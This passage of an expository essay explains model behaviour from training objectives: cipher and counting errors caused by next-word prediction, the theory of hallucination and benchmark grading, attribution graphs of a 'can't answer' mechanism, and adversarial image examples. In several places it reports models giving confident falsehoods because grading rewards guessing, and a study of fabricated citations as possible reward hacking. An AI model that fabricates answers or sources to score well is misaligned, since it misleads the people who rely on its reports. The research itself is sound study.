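For line breaks, the computational level is easy to state. Whoever formatted the text started a new line whenever the next word would have exceeded the line width, so it is correct to predict a break only in those places. It follows that a network needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word, but we can't infer where or how it stores them. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the mechanism with probes and made little progress, partly because they had not distinguished the character count from the line width. They made headway only after an automatic search for features showed them what to look for. In Marr's defense, a more careful analysis of the task would have separated the count from the width, but it would not have revealed that the model records the width only at line breaks.

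The theory of the months is harder to classify. For word embeddings, it comes close to the kind of theory Marr wanted. The objective is to reproduce the table of word pairs with a limited number of coordinates, the waves are the best way to do so, and the seasons explain the table's symmetry. But the theory explains a representation, which Marr placed at the algorithmic level, and few people want to reproduce a table of word pairs for its own sake.

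Language models are trained to predict the next word, and nobody has derived the circle from that objective. A model could place the twelve months at arbitrary, well-separated points, and later layers could still make the same predictions. The theory for these models mainly explains how training produces a structure, not why that structure is right. Karkada and colleagues similarly distinguish research on how such shapes arise from research on how a model uses them.

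Gurnee and colleagues explain why a curve is better than a straight line for counting. If the count and the width were each a single number, the attention step could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the point where the line is nearly full. The attention step can rotate a curve until the matching values line up. The curve's ripples also help keep 150 counts distinct in only six dimensions. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman look for explanations of this kind, which treat limited resources as part of the problem. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks. The counting curve emerged just as the predictions became accurate, as one would expect if the curve was useful.

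The ripples could come from either word statistics or the task. Gurnee and colleagues derive them by starting from a table in which each count resembles only its neighbours, then keeping the strongest patterns. Karkada and colleagues do the same with a table of word pairs counted from text. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at how the model uses the shape. GPT-2 has a circle of months but cannot do the calendar sums that would make it useful, which favours an origin in word statistics, though the circle may help with other predictions. A running count of characters has no row in the table of word pairs because it is not a word, so its curve needs an explanation from the task.

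## Errors predicted from next-word prediction

The theory of the months explained circles that researchers had already seen. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead derived the mistakes that next-word prediction should cause, then tested for them. (*Autoregression* means predicting each word from the words before it.) People use language models to decode ciphers or sort lists, but the models were trained mostly to predict internet text. McCoy and colleagues compare the resulting mistakes to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs.

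### How a likely sentence can beat the right one

A *shift cipher* replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Rot-13, the cipher with a shift of 13, turns "chanted" into "punagrq". A coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so how common that decoding is in ordinary text should make no difference.

Bayes's rule shows why it might make a difference to a next-word predictor:

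P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding. The second measures how likely that decoding is as text, without considering the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second has no effect. But a trained network is rarely certain. Suppose the first factor is 9 times larger for the correct but rare sentence than for a common wrong one, and the second is 100 times larger for the common sentence. The odds on the wrong answer are then 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent. If the network decoded more reliably, so that the first factor was 1,000 times larger for the correct sentence, that probability would fall to about 9 per cent.

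The ideal solution would never make this error. The argument works only if the network decodes imperfectly, and the objective doesn't determine how imperfectly. It can therefore predict which examples will be harder, but not how often a model will fail. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

1. *Output probability.* Models should be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
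2. *Task probability.* Models should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity, because training gave them more examples to learn from.
3. *Input probability.* Likely inputs should help too, but less often, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The effect should be large only when the answer depends on having met that particular input before.

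### Tests on the models of 2023 and 2024

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 on eleven tasks, and asked for each answer directly, without written reasoning. To vary the probability of the answer, they took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the result. One coded message, for example, decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and another to "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" An earlier and longer version of the article, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), gives GPT-4's accuracy:

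| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when there were 29, a number that is much less common in text. A model that answered "30" for every list about that long would get similar scores, so the 97 per cent doesn't show that GPT-4 could count to 30. But the argument does predict a bias towards "30". To separate the effect of how common a number is from that of how large it is, McCoy and colleagues picked numbers at least twice as common as the numbers on either side. The models were much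 more accurate on these than on their neighbours.

The second prediction also held. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts online, and fewer than 3 per cent with any other shift. A shift of 12 is no more complex than a shift of 13, but it is over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

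Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model cannot work out from the name. This is the most impressive of the three results, because someone who only expected unusual things to be harder would not have predicted the difference between the effects of input and output probability.

Some wrong answers also fit the theory. GPT-4 decoded "their names were chanted" as "their names were changed", and on sentences with one such unlikely word it gave the likelier version more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which it could barely decode, it once turned a sentence about a university professor into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. When the model gets almost no usable evidence from the coded message, it produces the most familiar text. Other errors are harder to explain. GPT-4 decoded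 "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the prompt was about ciphers. Saying that a next-word predictor should expect such words after such a prompt would be fitting the theory to the error afterwards.

These results don't show that predicting one word at a time causes the errors. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a word sequence is, and that any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to how common a task is.

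### Writing out the steps

Many of these tasks are easier one step at a time. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode single words by writing one letter after another. This raised GPT-4's accuracy from zero at most shifts to an average of 32 per cent. Accuracy generally fell as decoding required counting more places up or down the alphabet. It rose sharply at a shift of 13, which requires the most counting but is the most common.

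The probability of the answer still mattered, changing GPT-4's accuracy from 26 to 70 per cent. The results for a shift of 4 show how:

| Out of 100 words | All letters written correctly | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Likely words | 26 | 53 |
| Unlikely strings of letters | 21 | 8 |

GPT-4 decoded the letters about equally well in both cases, but then often gave a likelier word than the one it had spelled out. After writing S, T, A and Z, for example, a model might answer "STAY", which corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake but otherwise makes it wrong. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* reports a much tighter link between steps and answers in experiments from 2026. When models stated the intermediate result at every step and nobody interfered with their reasoning, they did not reach correct answers through incorrect steps. GPT-4 had also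 written down every letter, so stating the steps is evidently not enough by itself to ensure that the answer follows from them.

### What training for reasoning changed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a model from September 2024, to reason at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version, which did much better than the earlier models on rare tasks. For instance, its accuracy was 100 per cent on joining the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent on joining the second letters.

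o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. o1 was worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order when every word began with "i", and worse at a shift of 12 than at a shift of 13 when the answer was an unlikely sentence.

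OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to write more before giving an unlikely answer. It also wrote far more for a shift of 12 than for 13, and for second letters than for first. Its accuracy was nearly the same in these cases, so the rarer task took more computation without causing many more errors. The other three pairs of common and rare tasks showed almost no difference in length.

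*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gives more mixed evidence on whether models do better at more common tasks. In its tests, models had to infer a cipher from three examples. The full version of o1 decoded 79 per cent of texts in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, but only 60 per cent in rot-13, though rot-13 is probably more familiar. Predictable text did seem to help. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59 to 25 per cent, and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24 to 6 per cent. Models also often replaced words with synonyms, an unlikely mistake for someone decoding letter by letter.

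### Adding the reward to the theory

If developers reward a model for decoding messages exactly, the ideal solution depends on how often each answer is correct in the rewarded problems instead of how common each sentence is on the internet. If the rare sentence and the common one are equally frequent in those problems, the 9-to-1 evidence from the earlier example gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, up from 8 per cent.

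With the usual penalty for straying from the earlier model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

earlier probability × e^(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the cipher example, the earlier model favoured the wrong answer by about 11 to 1. Suppose the right answer earns one point and the wrong one none. With β = 0.5, the best policy still gives the wrong answer a probability of 60 per cent, but with β = 0.2 only 7 per cent. A weaker preference for likely text is therefore what one would expect from a model that has had both kinds of training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation for o1, because the company has not published the details of its training.

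McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to include every kind of training a system has had. This is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They can attribute o1's improvement to the reward and its remaining errors to next-word prediction, and they could have explained almost any mixture of the two in the same way. A stricter test would be to predict how large the remaining effect of next-word prediction should be.

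Later training can also add new preferences. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines which numbers language models choose when free to pick any number in a range. Models did not avoid round numbers before they were trained to follow instructions, but afterwards they almost never picked a multiple of 10 from a range up to 100. Someone who knew only that round numbers are common in text would have expected the opposite.

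### Counting in the models of 2026

No one seems to have directly repeated the cipher tests on models from 2025 and 2026, so the best recent evidence comes from counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many items there were. Each model counted almost perfectly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

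Below its limit, a model is nearly always right, whether or not the answer is a round number. Beyond the limit, answers that are off by more than ten tend to be round numbers. The Bayesian argument implies this pattern, since a model should favor common answers only when the evidence is weak. But the argument doesn't explain all the errors. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the limit, and answering 237 instead of 337 doesn't swap a rare number for a conspicuously common one.

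Reasoning helped less than it had with ciphers. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that a running total is useful only if the model can tell which item it has reached, which it can't do when the items are identical.

Models that count repeated actions in videos show a moderate tendency to answer with common number words. *RepProbe* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between the frequency of a number word and how often the models gave that number, and 10 made up 13.7 per cent of their answers. But when the researchers compared the models' probabilities for the words "one" to "twenty", one model favoured "fifteen" and another "eighteen", neither of which is especially common.

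### Tokenisation and missing skills

Language models receive tokens instead of letters, and rare words often split into more tokens. This could make unlikely answers harder for reasons that have nothing to do with their probability. Several results count against that explanation. The models in the original study passed a spelling test on their tokens, and reversing a list of words requires no spelling at all. Prabhakar and colleagues used only seven-letter strings made of two tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues found that seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, although the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. (They were also easier to tell apart.)

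The form of the input does matter in other ways. One model in Dai and Fan's study could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

Rare tasks may also require a skill that common ones don't. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved unusual letter puzzles about as well as people once it could run code to count positions. GPT-4 may have memorised the letter pairs of rot-13 but had to count places for a shift of 12. That would complement the frequency account, which explains why it had memorised one cipher and not the other. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers in place of letters, so arithmetic was not the obstacle.

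### Where the count goes wrong

Ait Hou and colleagues also studied the internal workings behind an error like answering 30 for 29. Given 11 items to count, the language model Qwen 2.5 32B often answers 12. In one comparison, it was right every time for lists of 10 but only 5 per cent of the time for lists of 11. Yet when models answered wrongly, a linear probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases. In Qwen, support for the correct digit grew in the middle layers, but later layers overrode it.

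The Bayesian account attributes such errors to weak evidence about the right answer. Here the activations seem to contain the evidence, but the output doesn't reflect it, which nobody could have learned from the answers alone. If so, teaching the model to count better might not fix the errors.

Other models made different errors. OLMo 2 favoured a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1 tended to count too low. All had learned to predict text, so the objective alone does not explain the differences. Even the same error may have different causes. Gemma 2 27B, like two Qwen models, tended to give even numbers for odd-length lists. Reversing and halving the output of one late part of the network corrected 20 to 25 per cent of the errors in the Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma. In the larger Qwen model, this change fixed 84 wrong answers but spoiled 182 correct ones.

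None of this is a full circuit-level explanation. In six open models, Dai and Fan found that changing the count that a probe can read at the last position almost never changed the answer, whereas replacing the whole final-layer state did. So the output does not depend on that count. A full explanation would identify what the output does depend on and show whether the parts of the network that favour common numbers also favour common sentences. If they don't, the counting errors and the cipher errors need separate explanations at the algorithmic level, even though one argument from the training objective predicted both.

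## Why language models state falsehoods

A coded message or a list of items contains everything needed for the right answer. Language models also state falsehoods when asked for facts that the prompt does not contain. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

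*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a task-level explanation of false statements, deriving them from how developers train and grade models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces some false answers from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to particular groups of features inside it.

### From classifying statements to generating them

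Kalai and colleagues begin with a model that has learned from text but has had no further training. They assume, generously, that the text contained no errors. They then imagine a test in which the model classifies statements as valid or not. Half of the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can take this test, by accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that does badly on the test must also generate errors:

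error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly *calibrated* the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements actually occur.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50 per cent. The model accepts no dates, so δ is zero. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

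A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because text that mentions a birthday usually gives the date. Training on text works against such miscalibration. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the average penalty, so training tends to make δ small.

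The ideal solution would not hallucinate either, because a model that exactly matched the source of its error-free text would produce only valid statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that learning to match it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Their explanation therefore depends on treating limited data as part of the problem, much as Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman treat limited computing resources.

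### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts, such as birthdays, are missing from a model's training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. The chance that the next mention would concern someone new is then about 200 in 1,000. A calibrated model can only guess at new people's birthdays, so it should be wrong about 20 per cent of the time. The model could have memorised the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once, but their number matters because a text with many facts that appear only once has probably left out many others.

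The exact theorem is weaker than this rule of thumb. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For 1,000 examples the third term is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For 100 million, with *s* at 20 per cent and perfect calibration, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18 per cent.

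Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a version without prompts or "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations and found that errors rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training examples worsened the models' calibration and in some cases halved their errors, as the δ in the bound allows.

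One limitation of the theory is that it has little to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a fact is anything the source of the text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. Real text repeats many misconceptions, which a model can learn.

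References to books and articles are harder to explain. Publications usually appear in many places, such as journals, CVs and other articles' reference lists, so few should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in a later version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such facts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but one of the best-known kinds of hallucination remains largely unexplained.

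### How grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further, partly to stop them stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a passable answer that contained falsehoods.

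If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, a model that is right with probability *q* can expect to score

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

by answering. This is better than the zero for abstaining only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score if 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty, because otherwise a model has no way of knowing how cautious to be. The *Nature* version shows what ordinary grading hides. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, two OpenAI models did as follows:

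| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8 per cent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 per cent.

In February 2026 the researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading the method looked harmful, because it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they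 answered normally. They would have done better to abstain every time, so stating the penalty was evidently not enough to make them abstain when they should have.

### Training with a different reward

In these experiments, the researchers changed how they graded finished models. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out, a reformed benchmark affects training directly only if developers also train on it. Several teams therefore changed the training reward, mostly in small models.

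*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding the model Qwen-3-4B for saying "I don't know" cut its wrong answers on medical multiple-choice questions from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, while it declined 41 per cent of the questions. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, decline every question. The reward had little effect on open-ended questions, because the models so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

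The threshold formula can explain why a model keeps answering under a penalty meant to make it abstain. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model was right on 70 per cent of the school maths problems it answered, so any penalty above 2.34 should have made abstaining the better policy. The model kept answering at a penalty 25 per cent above this threshold. Within 40 training steps, its accuracy had risen past the 75 per cent now required, so answering was again the better policy. At four times the original threshold, answering required 90 per cent accuracy, and the model reached only 77 and 80 per cent in two runs.

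In an earlier attempt to train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, the model behaved the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a reason in the training procedure. The procedure samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of the answers are right and half wrong. With a penalty of 1 the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a penalty of 9 they are 1 and −9, but the subtraction and division turn both pairs into 1 and −1, which removes the size of the penalty.

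He and colleagues, at ByteDance, removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the accuracy requested in the prompt rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions their model declined rose from about 19 to 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 requested. One could have predicted the direction of this change by analysing the objective, but not that a standard step in training would prevent it.

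A more cautious model often gives fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. *KARL* (2026) reports that several earlier methods reduced accuracy considerably, but that rewarding abstention according to what the model knows cut two models' hallucination rates by 38.6 and 20.3 per cent on a set of factual questions and slightly raised their accuracy.

Some public tests now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79 per cent of answers right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, and two Gemini 4 models had the lowest, at 4 per cent. An earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67 per cent and a net score of 43, which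 implies that it answered about 24 per cent of questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of nearly three-quarters. A tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a hallucination rate of 1 per cent, perhaps because it declined most questions. Knowing many facts and declining to guess are different skills. The rankings can't show whether new grading improved either skill, because developers changed much else at the same time.

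### How to make an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know which internal steps lead from a particular prompt to a particular answer. They draw these steps as an *attribution graph*, which they make and test as follows:

1. *Build a replacement.* A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the units do, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
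2. *Fit the replacement to one prompt.* They add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also copy the original model's attention weights, which the graph therefore doesn't explain.
3. *Trace the contributions.* They calculate how much each active feature strengthens or weakens later features and the answer.
4. *Simplify.* They remove features that contribute little and group the rest by meaning, partly by hand.
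5. *Test the original model.* They strengthen or suppress a group of features in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

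### A default of not answering

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt was not formatted as a conversation. The name is not well known, and the most likely continuation is the name of a sport. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

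The attribution graph for the apology contained a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer". Features that respond to any conversation with the assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activated others labeled "known answer" and "known entity", which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

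Models also often invent academic papers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined. In the Karpathy prompt some of the known-answer features were weakly active, as if recognising his name had been enough to suppress the default. Interventions on the original model mostly supported this account:

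| Question | Usual answer | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes replies with words such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate unknown-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Gives a false answer |
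| A paper by Karpathy | Wrong paper | Strongly suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The third result did not fit. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. Work on another model gives some support, however. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes work by Ferrando and others, who found similar features in that model and confirmed by intervention that they affect its answers, though only in English.

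### What each explanation predicts

Kalai and colleagues' analysis does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so it gives a reason to expect false answers from a network nobody has inspected. It also predicts which way a penalty should shift a model's behaviour. Neither conclusion follows from a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the analysis can't identify the features that led the model to name the wrong paper for Karpathy, or what to suppress to prevent the error.

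The two explanations also differ on whether a person's fame affects false answers. In the statistical account, false answers depend on how often the training text answers a particular question, such as when someone was born, and not on how often the person's name appears elsewhere. If recognising a name suppresses the default of declining, then among equally rare facts, models should give more false answers about famous people. Karpathy and Batson fit this pattern, but a single pair of names is not enough to test it.

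Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a more radical criticism of Kalai and colleagues. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, they argue that no reward can cure hallucination, because a transformer has to keep producing text and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. They regard a learned "I don't know" as just another pattern of words, and propose an external program that checks claims against a database. OpenAI's summary of Kalai's research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says instead that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. The circuit's "can't answer" features are good evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that no such mechanism exists, since these features help determine whether the model answers. A weaker version of their claim could still be true, because the mechanism seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, and a model can recognise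 a name without having the fact the user wants.

Invented references remain a problem for both explanations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Training after the initial stage raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in models that had this later training, but not in most models without it. This looks like the effect of rewarding answers that seem well supported.

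To separate incentives from ignorance, Naboulsi compared questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no correct citation. A model is unlikely to produce a correct reference for either, but the honest answer differs. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It did not, even after Naboulsi added three models to make the test more sensitive. The models may just have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to cite something. Naboulsi concludes that researchers would need to change the reward during training to show that it is responsible. Researchers could also check whether a request for sources suppresses the "can't answer" features, which no one seems to have done.

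## Why tiny changes to an image fool a classifier

A language model that invents a birthday usually lacks the fact it needs. An image classifier can give a wrong answer even when the right one is plainly visible. Since about 2013, researchers have known that changing a picture by an amount too small for people to notice can make an accurate classifier mistake a dog for a frog. The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*. An attacker who has a copy of the network can make one by repeating three steps:

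1. Work out, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the wrong answer more probable.
2. Nudge all the pixels in those directions.
3. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit, scale it back.

This resembles training, except that the attacker adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone.

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers, scaled here to between 0 and 1. Attacks commonly keep the square root of the summed squared changes to at most 0.5, which allows every number to change by about 0.009. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard network classified 95 per cent of new photographs correctly, but none after an attack of this size.

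### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues trace this weakness to the network's task. The training objective rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears or tails over any other pattern that predicts the label. If photographs contain faint patterns that predict their labels, a network trained for accuracy should use them, and an attacker can fool it by reversing those patterns with faint changes to the image.

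Their definitions are for two classes, with the label *y* equal to +1 or −1. A *feature* is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

E[*y* *f*(*x*)] > 0,

where E is the average over images. It is *robust* if this remains true after the worst change δ that the limit allows:

E[min over δ of *y* *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0.

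A useful feature that fails the second test is *non-robust*.

In an invented example, each of 3,000 numbers in a picture averages 0.004 above normal for cats and 0.004 below for dogs, with independent random variation of about 0.1. One number alone identifies the animal only 52 per cent of the time. But the sum of all 3,000 averages 12 above normal for cats and 12 below for dogs, with a random variation of only 5.5, so it identifies the animal about 99 per cent of the time. On the scale used in the definitions, the sum's usefulness is 0.91. An attacker can lower every number in a cat picture by 0.008, which would hardly affect the outline of an ear but moves the average sum from 12 above normal to 12 below. The usefulness then becomes −0.91, and the accuracy falls to about 1 per cent.

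Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built one such feature for telling trucks from frogs by adding up many fragile patterns that were each of little use. Goh also found a flaw in the definition of these features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. So meeting the definition doesn't prove that a feature's fragile patterns carry information about the labels.

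The ideal solution would still label the altered picture "dog", because people still see a dog in it. But the training data contains no altered pictures, so the explanation depends on which of the available patterns a network learns. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team accepts that a network need not learn every useful but fragile pattern in its data.

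### Two altered training sets

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the fragile patterns from the training images. They began with a network that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which the training images are themselves under attack, so that relying on fragile patterns doesn't pay. For each photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until this network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. The result kept the original's label. Anything left over from the unrelated photograph could not help to predict that label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way:

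| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Attack up to 0.25 | Attack up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Stripped images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images made the same way from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row, the control, shows that the procedure itself does not produce the resistance. Later tests found less resistance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger attack with a different limit, which let each number change by at most 4/255, and accuracy fell to about 12 per cent. Either the stripping was incomplete or the data are not the only cause.

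In a second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph until a standard network put it in the next class on the list, then labelled it as that class. Every dog was labelled "frog" and every cat "deer", so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still gave the correct label to 43.7 per cent of normal photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On photographs of nine broader classes, the figure was 64.4 per cent.

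If the network had learned from what people see, it would have given the test photographs the shifted labels, calling dogs frogs, for example. It did so for only 16.2 per cent of them. When the researchers instead used an adversarially trained network to make the altered images, the network that learned from those images gave the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time and the right one 5.8 per cent. So the useful information in the original experiment came from the fragile changes. Few people would have expected this result, and the experiment could easily have failed. As the team points out in its responses, if the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first network, a second network could not have learned anything from them about normal photographs.

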